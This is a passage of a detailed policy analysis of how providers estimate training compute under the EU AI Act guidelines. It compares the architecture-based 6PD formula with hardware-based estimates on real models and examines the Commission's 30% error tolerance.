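A transformer's layers also contain an attention step, which calculates how relevant other tokens in the context are to each token and combines information from them. The context is the text that the model processes together. The attention step multiplies activations by one another, so the compute it needs depends on the length of the context and is not reflected in P.

The European Commission explains in footnote 13 of the July guidelines when a provider can ignore this compute. It considers the 6PD formula suitable for a dense transformer whose parameter count is "significantly larger than one twelfth" of the context length in tokens. The April draft had the same test.

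Any realistic language model would meet this condition. One twelfth of a 131,072-token context is about 10,900, and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters. A model with one billion parameters would reach the limit only with a context of 12 billion tokens.

The test in the paper that the Commission cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, compares one twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters. The Commission appears to have confused the two, which differ greatly. A model with 100 billion parameters might have a width of only about 10,000.

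The twelve comes from the proportions of a standard transformer. With K layers, width W and a context of T tokens, Kaplan and colleagues give these approximations:

Parameters: P = 12 × K × W²

Forward pass per token: 2P + 2 × K × T × W

The second term is the compute used by attention. Dividing it by 2P, which is 24 × K × W², leaves T ÷ (12 × W). The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass for both terms, so the ratio is the same for training as a whole. If the width is one twelfth of the context length, attention uses as much compute as the 6PD formula counts in total. A provider can therefore ignore attention only if the width is many times larger than one twelfth of the context length, as it was in the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

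The table shows the extra compute, as a percentage of 6PD, for three widths. With these proportions, a model with 20 layers of width 2,048 has about one billion parameters, and one with 80 layers of width 10,240 has about 100 billion.

| Width | 8,192-token context | 32,768-token context | 131,072-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 33% | 133% | 533% |
| 10,240 | 7% | 27% | 107% |
| 16,384 | 4% | 17% | 67% |

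Leaving out attention affects estimates for small models the most. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of small but capable models, includes the context-dependent term in its compute estimates for this reason. Suppose a provider trains the one-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in contexts of 8,192 tokens. The 6PD formula gives 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Including attention raises the total to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 threshold.

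Epoch AI counts twice as much computation for attention as Kaplan and colleagues do. Its formula includes two multiplications for every pair of tokens, one to calculate relevance and one to combine information. But in most language models, a token uses only the text before it, which on average is half the context. If the software skips the other half, the computation for attention falls to the figure in the table. If it calculates everything and then discards half, the chips do twice as much work, and the 107% becomes 213%.

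The context length that a company advertises is a poor guide to training compute, because most training uses much shorter texts. Erben and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B was trained mostly on contexts of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of training on texts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula misses about 6% of the detailed figure. Averaged over the training tokens at the model's width of 16,384, the ratio above predicts a similar gap, about 7% of the simple estimate.

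A longer final stage would change the result. At a width of 10,240, training on 131,072-token contexts for 5% of the tokens and 8,192-token contexts for the rest adds about 12% to the compute estimate. If half the tokens come in long contexts, it adds 57%.

Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if most training uses contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. That threshold is too high for many models. Attention adds 30% to the short formula's estimate at a context of about 37,000 tokens for a model with a width of 10,240, and at about 7,400 tokens for a width of 2,048.

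Mixture-of-experts models can also reach that point sooner, because they have fewer active parameters for their width and depth. Dividing K × T × W by the number of active parameters is safer for these models. For example, in a model with 60 layers, a width of 6,144 and 13 billion active parameters, trained on 8,192-token contexts, attention adds 23%, about twice the 11% that the rule for standard proportions would give.

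Many newer models use forms of attention that need less compute, so all these figures are too high for them. Trinity Large, for example, alternates between layers that use the whole context and layers that use only nearby text. If three quarters of the layers in a model of width 10,240 used only the nearest 4,096 tokens, the extra compute at 131,072 tokens would fall from 107% to about 30%.

DeepSeek-V4 goes further by merging groups of tokens into single entries. Some of its layers use only a selection of these entries, while others merge larger groups and use every entry. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the Pro model needs only 27% as much compute as the company's previous model to generate a token with a context of one million tokens, even though it has more active parameters.

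A provider could not use that 27% directly in an estimate under the guidelines. DeepSeek measured it in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", a unit that adjusts for numerical precision, whereas the Commission counts every operation equally. The provider would instead have to count the operations in each layer.

### Generated text

Developers increasingly train models on text that a model has generated. Generating a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so it requires about 2P operations instead of 6P, where P is the number of active parameters in the model that generates the text. The software stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. In long texts, attention adds to the compute in the same proportion as in training.

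When the Commission's rules require a provider to count the compute used to generate data, the provider adds 2P for each token generated to 6P for each token used in training. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and keeps 10 for training. If the samples are equally long and the same model does both jobs, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so generation is 77% of the total. Applying the 6PD formula only to the training tokens would leave out all the compute used for generation.

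Generating data takes more compute than training on it once the provider generates more than three tokens for each one it trains on. Fewer tokens are needed if the model generating the data is larger than the one being trained. For example, generating one token with DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 98 billion operations, while training the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on that token takes 78 billion.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores. If it trains once on every attempt, the compute is 8P per token. Generation accounts for a quarter of that, or a larger share if the developer discards many attempts. Some methods also run a fixed earlier copy of the model over the same text for comparison, which adds 2P per token.

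The share of training compute that goes into such methods varies widely. Erben and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as one extreme. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so generating the data took about 540 times as much compute as training on it.

By contrast, one of the later training stages of Tülu 405B, an open language model from the research institute AllenAI, used a very small share of the model's total compute. This stage taught the model to prefer better answers, using 150 million tokens. At 8P FLOP per token, including the comparison with an earlier copy of the model, the stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The model's total was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 80,000 times as much.

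In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office still considered pre-training "the vast majority" of the cumulative compute for the most advanced models, but it gave no figures. Erben and colleagues wrote that year that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

The few figures from 2026 show widely different shares of training compute going to post-training. In the Italian model EngGPT2, fine-tuning and other post-training used only 0.6% of the total. For Reflection's Beam model, reinforcement learning would have used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 5% utilisation, or 44% of the combined total with pre-training. At 10% utilisation, it would have used 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 61%. Reinforcement learning would overtake pre-training at a utilisation of only about 6%.

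These shares cover both generating text and training on it. Generation leaves chips partly idle, so a provider can't split the operations between the two tasks according to how many chips are assigned to each. It should instead count the tokens generated and the tokens trained on separately.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training estimate is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the 10^25 threshold, so a fairly small amount of generated text would be enough to cross it. Generating 3 trillion tokens would close the gap, as would generating 760 billion tokens (equal to 2.3% of the pre-training data) and training on them once.

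DeepSeek's training after that stage also shows why a provider can't simply add up the compute from every training run. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then used distillation to combine their abilities in one model. The Commission lets providers leave out the training of parent models used in distillation, so the final model's training counts but the specialists' training may not, however much compute it took.

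### Images and video

The 6PD formula assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. Many image models break this assumption because their convolutional layers slide a small filter across the image, applying the same parameters at every position.

For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 parameters. (A channel is one set of values covering the whole image, such as the amount of red at each point.) On an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the layer applies these parameters at 65,536 positions, so a forward pass takes 4.8 billion operations. If a provider treated the whole image as one token, it would calculate only about 74,000 operations. Doubling the image's height and width would quadruple the actual number of operations without adding any parameters.

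A provider therefore has to add up the operations for each layer at the image sizes used in training, then multiply the total by three to cover the forward and backward passes, and by the number of images processed. Epoch AI publishes formulas for common types of layer, but the one for convolutions, as printed, mistakenly squares the image's height and width and leaves out the size of the filter. For the layer above, it would give 3.5 × 10^13 operations, about 7,000 times too many. The correct count is twice the layer's parameters multiplied by the number of positions.

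Other image models are transformers. They divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token, so 6PD can work if D counts patches instead of images. A 512 × 512 pixel image contains 1,024 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so using the number of images for D would make the estimate about a thousand times too low.

Attention also takes more compute than in a typical language model of the same width, because each patch attends to every other patch, so the software can't skip any of the calculations. The ratio becomes T ÷ (6 × W). For a transformer of width 3,072, attention adds about 6% for the 1,024-patch image. A video with 120 frames of that size has 122,880 patches, and attention then takes almost seven times the compute given by the 6PD formula. Developers can compress the video before it reaches the transformer. If that reduces the number of tokens by a factor of 16, attention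 adds about 42%.

Models that handle both text and images may need a separate count for each part, because image patches and text tokens can pass through different parameters. A provider that adds an image component to an existing language model also has to check which parts were frozen during training, since each frozen parameter requires at most four operations per token, and only two if no gradients have to pass back through it.

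## How closely do the two methods agree on real models?

The two methods usually come within 5% to 25% of each other when the developer measured utilisation during the run, but they can differ far more when someone has to assume it. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in both of its hardware examples, though it does not tell providers to do the same. On the five training runs below, that assumption produces gaps of 20% to 74% between the two methods.

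### Five training runs calculated both ways

Comparing the two methods requires a model's active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours, and few developers publish all three. Three of the five models compared here date from 2025 or 2026: the Swiss model Apertus 70B, Reflection's Beam, and a small research model described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). The other two, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 but are well documented. The figures come from the developers' reports, except for Llama's chip-hours, which come from Meta's model card.

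| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Peak speed per chip (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 6 million (GH200) | 989 |
| Beam, pre-training | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.23 million (GB300) | 2,250 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger model | 3 billion | 500 billion | 6,300 (GH200) | 989 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.8 million (H100) | 989 |
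| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.664 million (H800) | 989 |

The next table shows training compute estimates from the 6PD formula, using active parameters, and from the hardware formula, assuming 50% utilisation. The last column gives the utilisation at which the two estimates would be equal.

| Model | 6PD (FLOP) | Hardware at 50% (FLOP) | 6PD is lower by | Results equal at |
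|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 41% | 29.5% |
| Beam, pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.31 × 10^25 | 74% | 12.8% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger model | 9.0 × 10^21 | 1.12 × 10^22 | 20% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 31% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 31% | 34.6% |

The 6PD result is within 30% of the hardware figure only if the last column shows at least 35%, which is 70% of the assumed 50%. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 fall short of 35% by less than half a percentage point. For Apertus and Beam, assuming 50% also moves the estimate from below the 10^25 threshold to above it.

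Measured utilisation closes most of the gap between the two methods. The larger model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* ran at about 415 TFLOP/s per GPU, which gives 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP over 6,300 GPU-hours, 5% above 6PD. For a smaller model from the same project, with 1.7 billion parameters, the estimate is 6% above 6PD. The utilisation figure probably comes from the same token and parameter counts as 6PD, so this agreement mainly confirms that the hours and tokens belong to the same run.

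### Llama 3.1 405B in full

The architecture-based estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware-based estimate starts from 30.8 million chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation the estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it is 5.5 × 10^25.

Assuming 40% utilization is realistic, since Meta reported 38% to 43%. The 38% comes from training on very long texts, for which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 380 TFLOP/s per GPU on 16,384 GPUs. The 6PD estimate is 14% below the hardware estimate at 40% utilization and 31% below the one at 50%, which is just outside the tolerance.

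Attention accounts for almost half of the gap between the two methods when the hardware-based estimate assumes 40% utilization. Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP includes attention and is only 26% below the hardware-based estimate at 50% utilization. Whether a provider's two results fall within 30% of each other can therefore depend on which architecture-based formula it uses.

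At 40% utilisation, the remaining difference is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 million chip-hours. Meta's total may include hours that produced no lasting progress, such as time spent restarting and reloading saved copies of the model, or hours from later stages such as fine-tuning. Hardware failures alone probably explain little of the difference, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours during Llama 3's training lowered utilisation by only 1%. An average utilisation of 37%, slightly below the range Meta published, would remove the difference.

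### Apertus 70B

Apertus is the most useful example for a European provider because its compute is not far below the threshold. Instead of using 6PD, its developers published a short script that adds up the operations in each part of the model. The script gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% more than 6PD.

The script's result is easy to reproduce from the published dimensions. For each token, the forward pass takes about 137 billion operations in the layers' matrices, 11 billion in attention and 2 billion in the final step that predicts the next token. Multiplying the total of 150 billion by three to include the backward pass, and by 15 trillion tokens, gives the published figure. The script counts each token's attention to the whole 4,096-token context, including later text. Counting only earlier text would lower the estimate to about 6.5 × 10^24.

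A separate measurement supports the reported 6 million GPU hours. *Apertus* reports a speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU hours. The speed is equivalent to about 325 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 33% utilisation. Even the much smaller jobs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, on 80 and 160 GPUs of the same type, reached only 39% to 42%.

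The choice of GPU hours can affect the estimate as much as the choice of utilisation. Applying 50% utilisation to the 8.8 million GPU hours that a realistic repeat would take gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the detailed count. Someone who took every figure except the utilisation from the developers' report could place the model well above the threshold.

The architecture-based method is also easier to extend when training continues. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that starts from the 70B model's weights and trains on about 2 trillion more tokens. The 6PD formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for those tokens. Because the Commission counts the compute used to produce the starting weights, the total is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP before fine-tuning and other post-training. A hardware-based total would need clean records of chip-hours from both projects.

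### Beam

Two small errors nearly cancel in Beam's 6PD estimate. Adding up the layers from the dimensions in the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that the 23.4 billion active parameters include the input embedding table. Removing the table's 0.8 billion parameters lowers the estimate from 3.34 × 10^24 to 3.23 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate also omits attention, which Reflection puts at about 2% of the total because most layers attend only to nearby text. Adding attention brings the estimate back to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

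The hardware-based estimate was 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only 77% of the time and assuming 18% utilisation during it. Reflection's utilisation figure leaves out attention and the embedding table, so the like-for-like comparison is with 3.23 × 10^24 FLOP, which the hardware-based estimate exceeds by 12%.

Rounding the 18% could account for up to three percentage points of that. The way Reflection averaged utilisation might explain some of the rest. The hardware formula needs an average over time, but the report gives an average "over executed steps". Suppose half the steps run at 20% utilisation and half at 10%. The average over steps is 15%, but the slow steps take twice as long, so the average over time is 13.3%. Using the average over steps would make the estimate 12.5% too high. Beam's speed dropped after each restart and took about 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal level, so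 there were many slow steps.

### How errors combine

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so what matters is each input's error as a percentage. If the errors are small and independent, the error in the result is approximately the square root of the sum of their squares:

error in C ≈ √(n² + l² + h² + u²)

Here n, l, h and u are the percentage errors in the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the utilisation. The largest error has the most effect on the combined error. If a provider has the right peak speed and knows its chip-hours to within 2% and its utilisation to within 10%, the combined error is 10.2%, and better records of the hours would barely reduce it.

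Whether the errors are independent matters a great deal when they are larger. Before a run, a provider might know the duration to within 15% and the utilisation to within 20%. The combined error is 25% if the two errors are independent, but if both values are too high by those full margins, the estimate exceeds the planned figure by 38%.

Errors in the expected training time and utilisation often offset each other. A provider that plans to train on a fixed number of tokens needs the same number of operations regardless of how fast its chips run. If it expects 20 days at 40% utilisation but achieves only 32%, the run takes 25 days and the compute does not change. The estimate will be wrong if the provider updates only one of these inputs. For example, using 25 days with the original 40% would make it 25% too high.

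When a provider adds up several training stages, it has to combine their errors in FLOP, because the same percentage error is fewer FLOP in a smaller stage. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 10%, and reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10^24, give or take 50%. The errors are 0.8 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the smaller stage contributes more of the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, they combine to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of the total.

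The square-root rule does not cover mistakes that always push the result in one direction. Leaving out attention always lowers an estimate, and using hardware FLOP utilisation always raises it if the software recomputes activations. *MLSYSIM* (2026) reports that a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips reached 57.8% hardware FLOP utilisation but 46.2% model FLOP utilisation. Using the higher figure would raise the estimate by 25%. A provider should correct such errors, since a wider margin would leave them in the estimate.

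### Errors that double or halve the answer

Using the wrong peak speed is the most damaging mistake in the hardware formula. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower connections between chips than H100s but the same peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used FP8, an 8-bit format, for most matrix multiplications. At 50% utilisation, replacing the 16-bit peak with the FP8 peak doubles the estimate from 4.7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost three times the 6PD result and only 5% below the threshold.

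Switching to FP8 doubles a chip's peak speed but raises actual training speed by less. When the Apertus developers tried FP8 late in the training of their 8B model, throughput rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. A provider that doubled the peak speed in its estimate but kept the old utilisation would have overestimated that period's compute by 58%. The model's errors also increased during the trial, so the developers went back to an earlier state after 300 billion tokens, which left chip-hours that contributed nothing to the model.

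Mistaking a sparse speed for a dense one also doubles the estimate. Nvidia's sparse 16-bit figure for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs comes to 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, twice the dense peak that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses.

Architecture-based counts can be wrong by a factor of two as well. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The annex gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the Commission's Model C, which has the same size and number of training tokens. Only the higher figure is above the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

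Most of the other figures in that comparison are also about half what the standard formulas give, including one for a stage that used only forward passes. The most likely reason is that a multiplication and an addition were counted together as one operation. A provider that copies a published FLOP figure, such as one for a model it plans to build on, should therefore check it against 6PD first.

### What a provider knows before and after training

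Most inputs are known almost exactly once the training run is over. Before it starts, the architecture-based method has the advantage because the provider chooses the model's size and the amount of data.

| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Exact once the design is final | Exact |
| Pre-training tokens | Planned, but the run may stop early or continue | Exact, from the data-loading records |
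| Chips and hours | Chips planned, hours uncertain | Almost exact, if the logs separate other work |
| Peak speed | Known for the planned number format | Known, if the logs record changes of format |
| Utilisation | A guess from tests or earlier models | Measured |
| Tokens generated during post-training | A guess | Exact, if the software also logs discarded text |

Small tests tend to overstate utilisation because chips in a large cluster spend more time exchanging data. The Apertus developers compared runs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs with the same amount of data per training step. Efficiency at 4,096 GPUs was 80% of its level at 32, so a forecast based on the smallest run would have been 25% too high.

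Utilisation can also change between training stages. Reflection measured 21% in steady pre-training, 13.7% when it trained Beam on contexts of 32,000 tokens, and 7.7% at 512,000 tokens. Part of that fall may occur only because Reflection's formula leaves out attention operations, which increase with context length. A hardware-based estimate that uses the 7.7% figure would leave them out too.

### Which method the Joint Research Centre study prefers

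Erben and colleagues compared the methods on models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information for both, and got similar estimates. They also cite earlier work, which found that the methods usually agree even when researchers have to guess some inputs, and differ by at most a factor of two. A poor guess can produce a larger gap. For Beam, assuming 50% utilisation gives almost four times the 6PD result.

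For regulation, the study mainly recommends the hardware-based method because it is simple, works with any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design and data. An outsider could also check a rough version of the estimate with help from the company that supplied the computing power. The study suggests that providers report averages for the whole cluster, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes and logs for each chip would be unwieldy.

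If the rules treat some techniques differently from others, however, the study considers only the architecture-based method precise enough, because chip-hours do not show which technique used the operations. For that reason, the study advised against excluding particular techniques, but the Commission's guidelines contain several such exclusions. By the study's reasoning, these exclusions strengthen the case for the architecture-based method, at least in stages that mix counted and uncounted work.

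The European Commission lets providers choose the method "as appropriate to what is being estimated", so they can use different methods for different stages. For the architecture-based method, Erben and colleagues recommend 6PD with active parameters in most cases, and a more detailed count if the hardware-based result differs "significantly", which they do not define. A provider may also need to check the utilisation and the hours, because in the Llama calculation a detailed count closed less than half of the gap at 40% utilisation.

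Neither method works well when a provider buys synthetic data from another company's closed model. The hardware-based method needs records from chips that the provider does not control, and the architecture-based method needs the number of active parameters, which the other company may keep secret. The provider may know only how many tokens it received.

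## Where does the 30% tolerance come from, and what exactly does it say?

Some inputs stay uncertain whichever method a provider uses, so the guidelines allow for error. In paragraph 123 of the July 2025 text (probably 120 once the numbering is corrected), the European Commission lets providers use any method if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The AI Office's consultation draft, published three months earlier, instead presumed approximations valid if they "modify the final result by less than 5%".

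The margin looks six times wider in the final text, but the two percentages apply to different things.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | Hardware-based or architecture-based | Any |
| Margin | Less than 5% | 30% |
| What the margin covers | Approximations within a calculation | The whole estimate |
| Effect of staying within it | The approximation is presumed valid | The provider may use the method |
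| Who judges the accuracy | Not stated | The provider |
| Estimate due before pre-training | Pre-training compute | Cumulative training compute |
| Synthetic data from other companies | "Reasonable estimates" if precise information is impractical to obtain | No separate rule in the annex |

### The 5% rule in the draft

The 5% rule dealt with shortcuts, such as rounding the chip-hours or leaving out a minor operation. The AI Office's own examples include similar shortcuts. For Nvidia's A100, they use a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s instead of 312 trillion, which lowers the result by about 4%. Leaving attention out of the count for Llama 3.1 405B lowers it by about 6%, slightly over the presumption's 5% limit.

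The draft did not forbid larger approximations, but a provider would presumably have had to justify them, whereas it could use smaller ones without justification. The AI Office also did not specify whether the 5% threshold applied to each approximation or to all of them combined. If it applied to each, a provider could make six approximations that each lowered the estimate by 4.9%, leaving the true total 35% above the estimate.

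A 5% limit on the whole estimate would have been hard to meet. In the draft, the AI Office used two methods to estimate the training compute of one language model, which had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The 6PD formula gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware formula, with 56% utilisation taken from the model's documentation, gave about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 7% more. The AI Office treated the second result as confirmation of the first. The July annex omits this model and uses only one method for each of its eight examples.

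The final July text is stricter than the draft for some providers. The draft set no numerical limit on the error in the total, and it let providers make "reasonable estimates" of the compute behind synthetic data they had bought or generated with someone else's model. Under the final text, the error in those estimates must fit within the overall 30%, which may be difficult for a provider that relies heavily on bought data.

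The draft also asked providers to report their estimate to the Commission to two significant figures. Rounding this way changes a number by at most about 5%, so it suited a fairly precise estimate. With a 30% margin, the second digit adds little information, because a reported 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP could stand for anything from 2.8 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25.

### How to read the 30%

The word "overall" means that the tolerance applies only to the net error in the total. A provider can be 50% wrong about a small training stage, or make two errors that cancel out, and still have an acceptable total. But inputs that are each within 30% of their true values can multiply to a total that is off by more than 30%.

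The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not of the true one, so it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. If the true total is 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, acceptable reports range from 3.1 × 10^25 (23% too low) to 5.7 × 10^25 (43% too high). Two acceptable estimates of the same model's compute can therefore differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

Llama 3.1 405B shows why the base of the percentage matters. The hardware formula at 50% utilisation gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the detailed architecture-based count gives 4.06 × 10^25. If a provider reported the higher figure and the lower one was correct, the correct figure would be 26% below the reported one, within the 30% margin. In the reverse case, the correct figure would be 35% above the reported one, outside the margin.

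A provider using its "best judgement" is the first to judge how accurate its estimate is, and the European Commission does not say how sure the provider has to be. Two providers could therefore sincerely describe their estimates as accurate within 30% even if one is much less reliable than the other. Suppose both providers' errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of 15% for one and 30% for the other. The first provider's estimates would land within 30% of the truth about 95% of the time, and the second's about 68% of the time.

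The paragraph also does not require providers to report the figure they think most likely. A provider that expected 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report 4 × 10^25, since the expected total is 25% above that and so within the 30% tolerance. But it is hard to call a figure the provider's estimate if the provider believes it is too low. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which would reveal such a choice.

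### The Commission's reason for a margin

The European Commission says it allows the margin because providers may struggle to get precise figures, for instance if they have to estimate compute before training has finished. It does not explain why the margin is 30%, and it cites no source for the number.

The lack of explanation is noticeable because the Commission did explain another number it changed. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists the draft's threshold for general-purpose models as 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 FLOP in July. According to a footnote in the guidelines, several of the draft's example models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission considered them unrepresentative because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

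The stated reason fits the final July guidelines better than it would have fitted the April draft. In April, the AI Office wanted only an estimate of pre-training compute before the main run, because providers might not yet know the cumulative total. Under the final guidelines, providers have to estimate the cumulative total at that point, so they must forecast the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data before they have a model to work on.

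The forecast's uncertainty depends on when the provider makes it. Erben and colleagues describe very high uncertainty 3 to 12 months before training, when a company is planning its infrastructure. They expect "high-confidence estimates" once the company has committed resources to pre-training, a few days to two weeks before it starts. If they are right, a company whose pre-training goes to plan needs a wide margin mostly for the stages after pre-training.

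The Commission's reason for allowing a margin is weaker once a model is finished, because the provider then knows most inputs almost exactly, but the margin is still 30%. The same margin applies to the 10^23 threshold and to modifications of other companies' models, because paragraph 123 covers every "relevant amount of training compute".

The 30% figure may come from the gap between the two methods. Erben and colleagues include a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, in which the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. When two estimates differ by that factor, the lower is 29% below the higher. A 30% margin would therefore cover a typical gap, at least when the provider reports the higher figure. But this is a guess, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

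### What the consultation responses said about measurement

The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) invited stakeholders to share their practical experience. The industry responses described below mostly dealt with where the thresholds should be and whether compute was a good measure. The form of the survey may have encouraged this, since none of the eight questions answered in *Consultation Response* (2025) by AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, was about how accurate an estimate should be.

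*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the most detailed request on measurement. It notes that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute, so figures from different companies may not be comparable. In the long run, it calls for the AI Office to support international work on a common method. Until then, it asks the Commission to let companies use "robust estimation methods" if they can explain how they arrived at their figures.

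In paragraph 123, the Commission comes close to granting that request by allowing any method and expecting documentation. It also adds a percentage, which the submission had not proposed. Neither text shows whether the submission influenced the wording.

The Commission accepted much less of what the submission requested on synthetic data. The submission argued that providers shouldn't have to track the compute used to generate this data, because generated datasets rarely end up in full in the final training data and isolating the compute for the parts that do is technically infeasible. The Commission exempted only publicly accessible data. Private samples count even if they are discarded, so providers at least don't need to isolate the compute for the ones they kept.

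The infeasibility argument is strongest for old or purchased datasets, since a company that generates its own data can simply log the tokens. The submission itself favours compute as a practical metric partly because providers will have to track it anyway, for instance to work out their energy consumption.

In its response, AFME accepts that companies can estimate compute but says precise measurement "is not always possible". It suggests that chip makers and cloud companies may need to change their service terms so that customers receive the necessary data, as some already do for carbon emissions. It also complains that model providers often keep their compute figures secret, so a bank that modifies someone else's model depends on what the original provider chooses to tell it.

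A margin of error does little for a bank in that position, because without a figure for the original model it may be unable to judge whether its own guess is within 30% or wrong by a factor of three. Better access to data, which AFME asked for, would help more than a wider tolerance.

The software industry association BSA (2025) objected to the "rigid, compute-based threshold" itself, which it said creates legal uncertainty and could misidentify the companies that the law covers. BSA wanted a more flexible, risk-based approach. More precise measurement would not meet that objection, because the threshold could still put a model in what BSA considers the wrong category even if its compute were measured exactly.

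Neither AFME nor the lobby-register submission comments on the 5% rule, so neither explains why the Commission replaced it.

### What the Joint Research Centre's experts proposed

Researchers also had a more direct route to the Commission. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 external experts in close collaboration with the AI Office. These experts also contributed to the consultation. The study by Erben and colleagues came out of this work, though its recommendations are its authors' opinions and not the Commission's.

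The study argues that rules on measurement should allow for imprecision, "for example through an allowed margin of error", because both methods give only approximations. They are approximate partly because software settings and the chips' own instructions affect how many operations a calculation takes. The study does not suggest a size for the margin.

For more reliable figures, Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report estimates from both methods. The model guidance in their first annex then combines the two estimates, A and B, into a harmonic mean:

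harmonic mean = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate and never more than twice that estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6PD gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the hardware formula at 50% utilisation gives 5.5 × 10^25, so the harmonic mean is 4.5 × 10^25. An ordinary average would be 4.6 × 10^25.

The choice of average matters more when one estimate is badly wrong. For Beam's pre-training, 6PD gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the hardware formula with an assumed 50% utilisation gives 1.31 × 10^25. The ordinary average of the two is 8.2 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 5.3 × 10^24. With the measured utilisation, the hardware formula gives 3.6 × 10^24. The harmonic mean is much closer to this figure but still almost 50% too high, so it would be better to find the wrong input than to average it in.

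The harmonic mean falls closer to the lower estimate, which is also an odd choice for a safety threshold. This reduces the error when the higher figure is wrong, as with Beam. But if the lower figure is wrong, for example because it leaves out attention or counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, the harmonic mean stays close to that wrong figure. Elsewhere, the same study favours overestimating when a provider can't separate number formats.

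The Commission adopted the idea of a margin but not the two checks. A provider may use a single method, and the guidelines do not mention a harmonic mean. The Commission follows the experts in counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, but it defines P as total parameters, while the experts use active parameters.

The guidelines also differ from the experts on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable data, because it is hard to audit from the dataset and counting it would treat companies that generate data differently from those that buy it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total. That left the Commission little room to exclude it altogether, even though it is one of the hardest parts of the total to estimate.

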